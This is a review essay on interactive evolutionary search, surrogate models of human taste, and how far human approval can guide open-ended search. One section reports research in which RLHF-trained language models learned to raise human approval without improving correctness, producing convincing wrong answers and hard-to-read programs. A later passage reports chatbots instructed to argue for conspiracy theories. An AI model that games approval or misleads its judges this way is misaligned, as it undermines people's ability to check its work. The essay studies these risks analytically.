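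The score may have been part of the problem, because it gives little credit for partial progress. Halving a mismatch from 1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty only from 0.99 to 0.92. Woolley and Stanley tested the score by giving NEAT the correct network structure for the simplest target, leaving only the weights to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the search less successful, since it would penalize the necessary ancestors more heavily. This argument is convincing for the Skull, but a score that gave more credit for partial progress might well have helped with the easier targets.

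A more serious problem is that the two searches had different tasks. Picbreeder's users had to find something interesting, while the automated search had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley say that a person who set out to breed the Skull from scratch would almost certainly fail. They argue that an evolutionary process should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, as Picbreeder did. That's reasonable, but the experiment still doesn't show that people are better than a program at reaching a chosen target.

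The failure also depends on the algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replicates Picbreeder with vision-language models as the users. It notes that quality-diversity search does better at finding the known pictures and that gradient descent works well.

Even the successful runs reproduced the Crescent with networks that had nearly four times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley think that a goal encourages piecemeal solutions, because each small patch that improves the resemblance is rewarded and adds a bit of structure. Some of the extra connections may come from longer runs, since NEAT adds structure as it goes. Successful Crescent runs took 3,500 generations on average, compared with 12 for the original.

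### Inside the networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied how pursuing a goal affects the inside of a network when the search reaches its target. They took the Picbreeder networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote each in a regular layered form that performs the same computation. Then they replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network for 100,000 steps to reproduce its picture. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

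Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the output of every node can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred skull's network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and the nodes before it show a disorderly patchwork.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the bred apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing a weight only distorted the picture, and in the trained apple it often changed the body, stem and color together.

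They call the inside of the trained copies a "fractured entangled representation". It's fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The bred networks instead come close to a "unified factored representation", in which each regularity appears once and independent features have separate controls.

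*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates the first half of this with the function y = |x|. A unified network could compute it as k·|x| with k = 1. A fractured network could use a·x for positive x and −b·x for negative x, with a and b both 1. The two networks give the same output for every x. Retraining both on only positive x until the slope there is 1.2 also raises the unified network's output at x = −1 to 1.2, so its function stays symmetric. The fractured network still outputs 1 at x = −1, so its function is no longer symmetric.

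Lehman and Stanley tested whether this matters for learning. They repeatedly trained networks on only part of the input, toward a variation and back again, and measured the damage to the rest. Picbreeder networks were damaged substantially less than their gradient-trained copies when the change suited the network's organization. A change that contradicted the symmetry, or one that was too large, could still break the network.

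### Why breeding might produce orderly networks

Picbreeder users saw 15 offspring on a screen, which showed them how a parent varied. A user had something to choose from if small changes to the network produced a wider mouth or a different expression, but she was likely to go back or give up on that line if they produced only smudges. Picking appealing offspring therefore also favored networks that changed in ways people found meaningful, even though the users weren't trying to build tidy networks and most of them probably never thought about the networks at all. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, found Picbreeder networks that resisted harmful changes but could still vary in useful ways. In one example, they traced this to modular structure that helped the pictures reproduce.

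Kumar and colleagues also stress the order of discovery. Symmetry entered the skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything like a skull. Each later picture inherited features from earlier ones. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull image, so nothing pushed it to find symmetry first.

Picbreeder doesn't establish that human selection was essential to finding small networks. NEAT starts with small networks, which probably helped. The bloated networks in Woolley and Stanley's runs suggest that NEAT isn't enough when the search has a fixed target. But novelty search, which involves no human selection, also found smaller networks than goal-seeking search in the maze experiments. The lack of a goal may therefore matter more than human selection.

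Orderly networks may be possible without dropping the goal. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a target picture and a second to compress the first's internal patterns. They rewarded the first network for being easy to compress as well as for drawing the right picture. With this addition, gradient descent produced a butterfly network whose internal patterns followed the butterfly's regularities much better. This result considerably weakens Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that orderly networks might require a more open-ended kind of search.

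The comparison of the networks is also narrow. It rests on three celebrated pictures and on judging by eye whether a change is meaningful. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they printed to show both kinds of network at their best, though they published all the others too. They ruled out some simpler explanations by showing that the disorder remained when they used more conventional node functions and when they analyzed the layers from a different mathematical angle. It is unclear whether the same disorder occurs in large models. Kumar and colleagues point to odd failures in language models as signs that it does, while *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can represent independent parts of the world in separate subspaces.

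### What pictures can tell us about other searches

Picbreeder shows that people can steer a search a long way without a shared goal, or any goal at all, and that their choices can shape more than the appearance of the pictures they choose. But pictures are unusually easy to judge. A user could compare 15 of them at a glance, and each one showed its network's output for every possible input. Someone who watches a robot walk or tries out a program sees only a sample of its behavior. Kumar and colleagues note that drawing the complete behavior of a language model would be intractable.

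Mistakes on Picbreeder, such as ugly pictures, were also harmless, so the site could keep everything and let users with opposite tastes follow separate branches. Neither policy carries over to a search that might produce a dangerous virus, since the people it could harm may have had no part in choosing it, and a separate branch doesn't protect them. Picbreeder's record suggests that rejecting unpopular artifacts loses a lot of good descendants, but we can't tell from it whether rejecting harmful ones would lose as many, because Picbreeder had no harmful ones.

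Inspecting only the finished artifacts can miss how they respond to change. A person who saw the two skulls side by side would endorse both and could not tell that one of them loses its form when changed. On Picbreeder, this difference came from the whole history of choices.

Users who wanted to understand a picture could open a viewer that showed the pattern at every node in its network and let them change the weights. This was practical because the average published network had only about 50 nodes and 147 connections. Secretan and colleagues thought that matching the nuance of traditional art might take networks orders of magnitude more complex, and probably no one could follow one of those node by node.

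## How much selecting can people do, and can a model of their taste take over?

A Picbreeder user who got tired could publish her picture and leave it for someone else to continue. Most interactive evolution has only one user, so the search ends when she stops. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi's 2001 survey of about 250 papers, gives the usual limit as 10 to 20 generations. Each generation is also small, because pictures have to fit on a screen together, and the user has to remember sounds or films, which play one after another.

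Someone who sees 15 candidates in each of 20 generations looks at 300 in all. Each automated run that failed to re-create Picbreeder's Skull went through 4.5 million pictures, 15,000 times as many.

People can do more if they are paid and can take breaks. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 participants each compared the same 600 pairs of app screens in about 2.5 to 4 hours of active work, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair. At that pace, 4.5 million comparisons would take one person 9 to 15 years of full-time work. Slow software also adds waiting time. The image generator in *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) needs 40 to 50 seconds to produce each population, so a user would wait about 15 minutes in total over a 20-generation session.

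Researchers mostly measure fatigue indirectly, by counting choices or timing them, and both measures can be misleading. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared decision times across several rating interfaces. One interface was significantly slower than another when people adjusted the colors of images, but not when they judged text summaries, so a time saving in one task may not carry over to another.

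### Fewer ratings, or more raters

In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a population of 100 candidates, showed the user nine of them and asked only which was best. The program then scored all the other candidates by how closely they resembled the user's pick.

They tested this on Onemax, an artificial problem in which the candidates are 100-digit strings of zeros and ones and the best string is all ones. A simulated user always picked the string with the most ones among the nine on display. Suppose the strings had six digits and the user picked 110110. Each string's score is the number of digits that match the pick, so 110100 scores 5 out of 6, while the perfect string, 111111, scores 4. The score therefore draws the population toward the latest pick, and the search improves because the next pick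 is usually a little better.

After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average, compared with about 50 in a random string. A conventional search, in which the user rated all 10 members of the population in each of 20 generations, did about as well but needed 200 ratings. Quiroz and colleagues report this as a tenfold reduction in user input. Letting each pick guide five generations instead of one raised the average to 76.

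Although the user gives fewer ratings, they still have to look at nearly as many strings, 180 (twenty screens of nine) compared with 200 in the conventional search. Testing with a simulated user can't show whether looking or rating tires people. Onemax is also a favorable test, because strings that differ in few places have similar numbers of ones, whereas two neural networks with similar weights may draw quite different pictures.

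Another remedy is to pay people to do the selecting. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, five cents to rate nine pictures. Five workers rated each generation and a run lasted ten generations, so each run cost $2.50 in pay. Other workers later rated the final pictures significantly higher than the starting ones, but only when the run had started from pictures that an automatic measure had picked as impressive. Paid selection also improved the layout of four fixed images, a task too dull to attract volunteers.

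Averaging the ratings worked badly in preliminary tests. A picture that two workers rate 5 and three rate 1 averages 2.6, so it loses to one that all five rate 3, even if the second picture is nobody's favorite. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore counted only how many workers rated a picture highest. This protects divisive pictures, but it doesn't let anyone follow the search continuously. Of the 620 workers in the picture experiments, 419 did a single task. They never saw the results of their choices, so they couldn't learn from watching a picture develop, as a Picbreeder user could.

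### How a surrogate model works

A surrogate model is trained on a person's past choices and predicts her later ones, so that she doesn't have to make all of them. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, thought this the most promising remedy for fatigue. A search for vases that differ only in height shows how it works:

1. The program collects ratings. The user gives a 20 cm vase 5 points, a 40 cm vase 3 and an 80 cm vase 1.
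2. It fits a model. A very simple one predicts the average of her ratings, weighting each by 1 divided by the distance in height.
3. It predicts. A 30 cm vase is 10 cm from the first, 10 cm from the second and 50 cm from the third, so its predicted rating is (5/10 + 3/10 + 1/50) / (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/50), or about 3.7.
4. It decides whether to trust the prediction. One possible rule is to accept predictions only within 10 cm of a vase she has rated. Another check is to hide some of her ratings from the model and see how well it predicts them.
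5. It asks again where it doesn't trust the model, adds her answers to the data and refits.

Without the fourth step, the model would also predict a rating for a vase two meters tall. The formula gives 2.7 because the model has no ratings of similar vases, though the number looks like mild indifference.

A program can use predictions of the user's ratings to run a much larger search in the background and show her only the best results. It can also sort the candidates by predicted rating, so that she mainly has to compare neighbors, which for fifteen candidates means 14 pairs instead of 105. If the order is roughly right, she has much less to keep in mind.

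Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tested surrogates for users' judgment in the design of a tiny vibrating machine part. Four hand-written fuzzy rules, which allow conditions to be partly true, predicted users' scores correctly 77 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that this halved the user's effort. Four kinds of learned classifier did well in validation but couldn't match the rules on data from the user tests, because people scored the designs so differently. A little engineering knowledge was more useful here than a flexible model, but it's less clear who could write similar rules for judging whether a picture is interesting.

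### Borrowing other people's taste

A surrogate needs enough ratings to be useful, and the run may end before it has them. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, suggested using models of earlier users in the meantime. In each generation, the program picks the earlier user whose model best matches the current user's ratings. If the current user rates three designs 5, 1 and 3, the program will choose a model that predicts 4, 2 and 3 over one that predicts 2, 5 and 3.

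In simulations, borrowing models of other users' taste sped up the search when the users were similar and could slow it down when they weren't. Henmi and colleagues then measured how much real people disagree. On a five-point scale, raters typically differed by about 1.1 points on micromachine designs, 1.5 on whether the lighting of a figure suited a film heroine, and 1.8 to 1.9 on logos. Compared with the simulations, these differences suggested that borrowed models would help with the first two tasks but not with logos.

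So pooling works best where people already agree, and open-ended search for art or games is probably more like the logo case. Pooling also means that other people's taste guides the start of a run, when a choice affects everything that descends from it. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) proposes a newer form of pooling, which learns from earlier users to speed up the first part of a new user's search.

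### Letting novelty search run between choices

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, reduced the number of human choices without modeling anyone's taste. Their users evolved robots for two deceptive mazes, a kind in which novelty search had beaten goal-seeking search. A user saw the paths of 12 robots, selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred one new generation from her selection. "Optimize" ran a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. "Novelty" made 250 variations on her selection and ran novelty search until it had at least 12 robots that behaved differently from those found so far in the session. The new robots then filled her screen.

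Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. Five others did six runs on each maze without the Novelty button. Woolley and Stanley also ran three automated searches, one of which earned rewards for passing waypoints along the correct route.

| Method | Robots tested, medium maze | Robots tested, hard maze | Human choices, medium maze | Human choices, hard maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
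| Person with Novelty button | 6,729 | 7,481 | 30.1 | 32.0 |
| Person without it | 12,741 | 24,447 | 148.8 | 1,179.5 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 | none | none |
| Search rewarded at waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 | none | none |
| Search rewarded for closeness to exit | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs | none | none |

With the Novelty button, a run on the hard maze took under seven minutes on average, including the time the person spent choosing. Novelty search alone took 3.5 times as long.

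People could see the way through the maze, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the results of those who had the Novelty button. The waypoint search had the route built into its rewards and still tested more than three times as many robots, and the people without the button could see the maze too. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, the 2012 preprint of this work, did not include the comparison with people who lacked the button.

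The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people, and the Step button made larger random changes for the group without Novelty. The figure of 1,179.5 choices also has a standard deviation of 1,837.9, so a few very long runs probably account for much of it. Even so, the gap on the hard maze is so large that novelty search very likely helped.

The method suits open-ended search because it works without the person stating what she wants or the program inferring it. But she sees only about 5 percent of the robots tested (32 screens of 12, or 384 of 7,481). That doesn't matter in a simulated maze, where an unseen robot can do no harm.

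### Learning from comparisons

Surrogates in interactive evolution are close relatives of the preference models that AI developers use to train language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two short clips of an agent's behavior was better, fitted a model to the answers, and used the model as the agent's reward while they continued to collect comparisons. Such models usually give each candidate a hidden value u and assume that

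P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

If A has a value of 2 and B a value of 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Fitting means finding the values that make her actual choices most probable. The formula allows for some inconsistency in her choices, and she never has to give anything a numerical score.

A single comparison carries little information, so recent work tries to get more from each answer. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the user picks several images out of a larger set. Choosing 3 out of 10 implies 21 comparisons, since each chosen image is preferred to each of the seven others. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let experts compare whole groups of simulated robot behaviors on one display. The experts gave 86.7 percent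 more preferences in the same time than when they compared pairs, and the agents trained on their answers earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs. But the experts judged by criteria the researchers had given them, so the study shows how fast people can apply a standard, which may be easier than working out what they like.

*Improving through Interaction* (2026) combines preference learning with evolutionary search. Its method, CMA-ES-IG, uses a person's rankings to search for robot behaviors. The person ranks only three behaviors at a time, to limit the load on working memory. The user study compared CMA-ES-IG with a plain evolution strategy and with a method that chooses questions by how informative the answers should be. Participants also reported how easy each method was to use and whether the robot seemed to adapt to them. These reports come closer to measuring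 the burden on people than counting clicks does.

Some programs also weigh the burden of asking questions. *QUIVER* (2026), an evolutionary search with several competing objectives, models the burden of its more complex type of question as c₀ × (1 + αn), where n is the number of such questions already asked and α is how quickly the user tires. At α = 0.15, the burden after 38 such questions is 6.7 times its starting level. As α rose from 0 to 0.15, the program cut its questions of all types from 159 to 70, and its average shortfall from the best result rose from 0 to 14 percent. The users were simulated, each setting had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

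*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) lets the program choose between asking an expert to compare two designs and measuring a design directly. When the expert's answers are expensive or unreliable, the program falls back on measurement. This safeguard is sensible in engineering, but a search guided by taste has nothing to measure instead.

Shrinking the search space can also help people get closer to what they want in 20 choices. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026), people steered car-wheel designs toward given target shapes. After 20 selections, they got significantly closer in a five-dimensional space than in a nine-dimensional one. However, users can't find wheels that the five-dimensional space leaves out.

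### Where surrogates fail

A shortage of labels is hard to avoid, since a normal session yields a few hundred ratings at most. In *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009) inferred ratings from how long a user took to sort each design as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They assumed that people quickly spot what they love or hate. They also warn that a poor surrogate model can misdirect the whole search, so that unsatisfactory designs pass for satisfactory ones.

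Ratings are inconsistent partly because people judge candidates against the others on the screen. *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics* (Wang and Takagi, 2005) corrects for this by carrying some candidates over to the next generation. If a design scores 3 in one generation and 2 in the next, the program adds 1 to every score in the later generation, on the assumption that the competition has improved. In simulations this made the search faster, as did training the model only on recent ratings. But a real user may have given the lower score because she had come to like the design less, in which case the correction would record a change in her taste as an improvement in the other designs.

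Takagi's survey cites simulations in which evolutionary search coped well with inconsistent judgments like those of real users. Quiroz and colleagues also found that small errors did little harm, but large ones nearly wiped out the gains. With five generations per pick and nine random strings on display, the average result fell from 77 ones to 75 when the simulated user's errors in judging strings had a standard deviation of 1, and to 65 when the standard deviation was 5. Showing only the highest-scoring strings made the search more sensitive to errors, because one mistaken pick filled the next screen with near copies of itself.

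The third failure is the most serious for open-ended search. A surrogate is least reliable on candidates unlike those it was trained on, and a search that optimizes for its scores may find the candidates it misjudges. Even without that optimization, the surrogate can miss what a person would notice. A model trained on Stanley's choices of alien faces could easily have given a low score to the one that was turning into his Picbreeder car, and he would never have seen it. A program can guard against this by asking the user about unfamiliar candidates, as in the fourth step of the vase example. But it has to ask more often as the search produces more novelty, so the surrogate saves less work.

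## How far can people's choices be trusted as a guide to value?

A surrogate model can at best reproduce a person's choices, so it also reproduces any flaws in those choices. People may choose what appeals at a glance over what is good, and their judgment may shift as they look at more artifacts.

### Breeding music by popular choice

DarwinTunes, an online experiment that MacCallum, Mauch, Burt and Leroy published in 2012, tested how far a search can get when guided only by appeal. The program kept a population of 100 short loops of computer-generated sound. Each loop played twice, giving listeners about 15 seconds to judge it (MacCallum, interview on KALW, 2012). They rated it from 1 ("I can't stand it") to 5 ("I love it"). Once listeners had rated 20 loops, the program paired the ten best at random and bred new loops from them, with some random mutation. According to New Atlas, the new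 loops replaced both the ten lowest-rated loops and the parents.

Inside Science reported that the program created 50,480 loops over 2,513 generations, and that 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings. That is about 1.7 ratings per loop, so a loop's survival often depended on the first impression of one or two people.

Ratings from the run itself would be a poor measure of progress. A listener in generation 2,000 heard only loops from around that time and might have rated a good one lower because the others were good too. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* describes how, after the run, the researchers had listeners rate 2,000 randomly chosen loops from different generations side by side. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then leveled off for the remaining 1,900.

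The listeners may still have had preferences after the leveling off. Science Illustrated's *The evolution of music* reports that by then new loops were less popular than their parents, so people could still tell better from worse, but breeding was losing the qualities they had picked. Clear chords and complex rhythms both made loops more appealing, and the biologist Chris Adami suggested in a commentary, summarized by the BEACON Center, that mixing two parents probably broke up good combinations of them. A loop might inherit chords from one parent that didn't fit the rhythm it inherited from the other. Picbreeder's users could avoid this by breeding from a single picture.

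*From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review of cultural evolution, notes that the harmony and rhythm of the loops moved toward what people commonly find pleasing in Western pop. It takes this as a sign that listeners chose on aesthetic grounds and not at random. It also suggests that listeners led the search toward what they already liked. It is much less clear whether they could have led it to music they would first have to learn to like, because a piece that needs several hearings would probably have died out after its first 15 seconds.

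### Where appeal is the value and where it is a proxy

The value of a music loop depends on little besides whether people like it. First impressions can still mislead. One person quoted in Scientific American called the DarwinTunes loops danceable but added that "you don't want to listen to them all night". Only more listening, by the same people or by others, could show that a first impression was wrong.

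Appeal is only a proxy for the value of artifacts such as programs and proofs. A program can fail on an input that nobody tried, however many people liked the look of it, and a proof can contain a mistake that all of its readers missed. If a fact about an artifact, such as a program's wrong output or a bridge's collapse, could show its admirers to be wrong, then popularity can't settle whether it is good.

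Many artifacts fall in between. An app screen can look attractive and still slow down its users, and a game level can look exciting in a screenshot but become boring after five minutes. Picbreeder is close to the music case, which makes some of its results hard to interpret. Its ratings had almost no correlation with how long a picture had evolved, but there was no separate measure of quality to show whether raters had missed an improvement.

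### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two tasks in which appeal is a proxy for correctness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of, usually as predicted by a preference model. One small model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers could check the output of both models, so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

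Wen and colleagues designed the reward for programs to imitate human checking. In a pilot study, people had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A correct program had to pass all the tests, about 34 on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

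Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a story question and ten minutes for a program.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preference model | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
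| Story questions, preference model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, but correctness hardly changed. The judges put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the programs from after training (558 seconds against 540). But those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. People who couldn't follow them relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

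Suppose a search produces 100 programs, of which 20 are correct, and a person chooses which ones enter an archive. If she accepts 90 percent of the correct programs and 30 percent of the wrong ones, the archive receives 18 correct programs and 24 wrong ones, so 43 percent of it is correct. If the wrong programs become more convincing and she accepts 48 percent of them, the archive receives about 38 wrong ones. She has then accepted about 14 more programs, but only 32 percent of the archive is correct.

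However, the size of the original effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

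They then repeated one of the three experiments, which used the general preference model, this time with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

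Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that how much this matters depends on what the judge can see. When the whole story was available, giving the right answer was a good way to earn approval, but without it, the model and the judge had little to go on besides the quality of the argument. An open-ended search could create the same problem without any bug if its artifacts became too complicated for a person to check in the time available.

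People can prefer a misleading source even when a search isn't trained on their approval. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it. Most search programs aren't instructed to persuade, as these models were, but the result is still a warning against measuring learning by whether people feel they have learned something. A later correction did reverse the effect on belief.

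### Standards that shift with what people see

Even a careful judge may apply a different standard at the end of a session than at the start. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6 percent, and by the end these people were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. A second group, for whom the share stayed at half, judged the colors consistently throughout.

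The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden instead of gradual. In another version, they told some people to judge each color consistently and offered some of them a chance at a $10 prize for doing so. The prize apparently helped somewhat, but the instruction alone didn't. The estimated drift, relative to the steady group, was 22.0 with neither, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with both.

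Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in moral judgments. They asked people to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This could be a problem for anyone who filters a search successfully. As bad artifacts become rarer, she may start rejecting borderline ones that she used to accept, unintentionally shrinking the permitted region. The reverse may be more dangerous. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. Similarly, if alarming artifacts gradually become more common in a search, each one may seem less alarming.

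A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a person rates how strange each artifact is from 0 to 10 and rejects anything more than 2 points above the recent average. When the average is 3, her limit is 5, so she rejects an artifact that scores 7. Once the average has risen to 6, her limit is 8, and she accepts the same artifact even though her rule hasn't changed.

The drift can also go in the opposite direction from the one seen with the dots. People who look for something rare in medical images usually become more reluctant to report it and miss more cases, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesions. This matters in breast screening, where cancer may appear in only 0.5 percent of images. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each answer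 if they were right. A person looking for rare dangerous artifacts could therefore become either too strict or too lenient.

### Finding out what one wants by grading

In the dots experiment, any change in standard counts as a mistake, but people also change their standards because they have noticed something. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, writes automatic tests for them, and picks the tests that best match the user's own grades. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

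The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and describe two forms of it. Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two people first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs did this, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

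Adding a criterion looks like learning, since the person has noticed a fault she hadn't thought of. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to classify. The two participants may have realized that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. We can't tell which from the grades alone.

Trying to be consistent also caused problems. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only because they had graded similar ones that way. A program that learned from those grades would have learned a view the person no longer held. With nine participants and one short task, the study can't show how common any of this is, but it does show that a person's first criteria may be incomplete even in a fairly dull technical job.

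Interactive evolution has the same difficulty, because Wang and Takagi's proposed correction for inconsistent scores can hide a real change in the user's taste.

Long exposure doesn't always move people much, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

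The experiment is good evidence that weeks of contact with a machine don't inevitably change what people think. It applies less directly to open-ended search. The chatbot argued only when the topic came up, which may have been seldom, and people already had opinions about the policy. Someone who breeds creatures or proofs of a kind nobody has seen before has no settled opinion of them, and the search supplies nearly everything she compares them with. In the experiment with dots, people's judgments changed within a few hundred trials, though nobody argued with them.

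### Better judgment or habit?

The learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues requires the observer to change, so changes in her judgment are more than a practical nuisance. Her loss has to stay fixed, but the artifacts she endorses can change. If she rejects an artifact in the first week and welcomes a similar one in the tenth, she may have come to understand it, as Go players have come to understand moves they learned from machines, or she may just have become used to it. Holding her to her earlier judgment would keep her from benefiting from what she learns, but always accepting her latest judgment would allow the search to gain her approval by wearing down her objections.

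Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two kinds of change when there is a right answer. It measures sensitivity, which is how well a person tells good from bad, as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of good artifacts she accepts, F is the share of bad ones she accepts, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Her threshold, which is how much it takes for her to accept something, is

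c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Consider a judge at the start of a search and two ways in which she might have changed by the end:

| Judge | Good artifacts accepted | Bad artifacts accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Later, if she has learned | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Later, if she has become used to them | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

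Either way, she now accepts 80 percent of the good artifacts, and she could point to many that she had wrongly rejected before. The two cases differ only in how many bad artifacts she accepts. If she has learned, she tells good from bad much better than before. If she has become used to the artifacts, she tells them apart about as well as before and accepts more of both.

But these measures require someone to know which artifacts are good. Levari and colleagues explain that they couldn't calculate them for their own experiments because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a face is threatening. The same is true of whether a picture is beautiful. A person's judgment of a program can be checked against the facts, at least in principle, because the program's appeal is only a proxy for its value. When appeal is itself the value, there is no such check and no simple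 way to tell learning from habituation.

### Why a certificate expires

Sheth and colleagues use their threshold for expected harm to state formally how a safety judgment can go out of date. If Rₜ(A) is the harm that the observer expects at time t from artifact A, and ε is the threshold, certification fails when there are times t < s < u for which

Rₜ(Aₛ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵤ) > ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the observer has seen five artifacts. She expects a harm of 0.05 from the sixth and 0.3 from the twentieth. Of the two, only the sixth is acceptable to her, so her approval of it is no evidence that she would approve of the twentieth. Sheth and colleagues apply the same condition to their measure of misfit with human values.

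The condition is easy to satisfy because one unacceptable artifact at any later time is enough. But it depends on the observer recognizing, with what she knows at time t, that the later artifact is too risky. She would accept an artifact that is harmful in a way she can't yet imagine.

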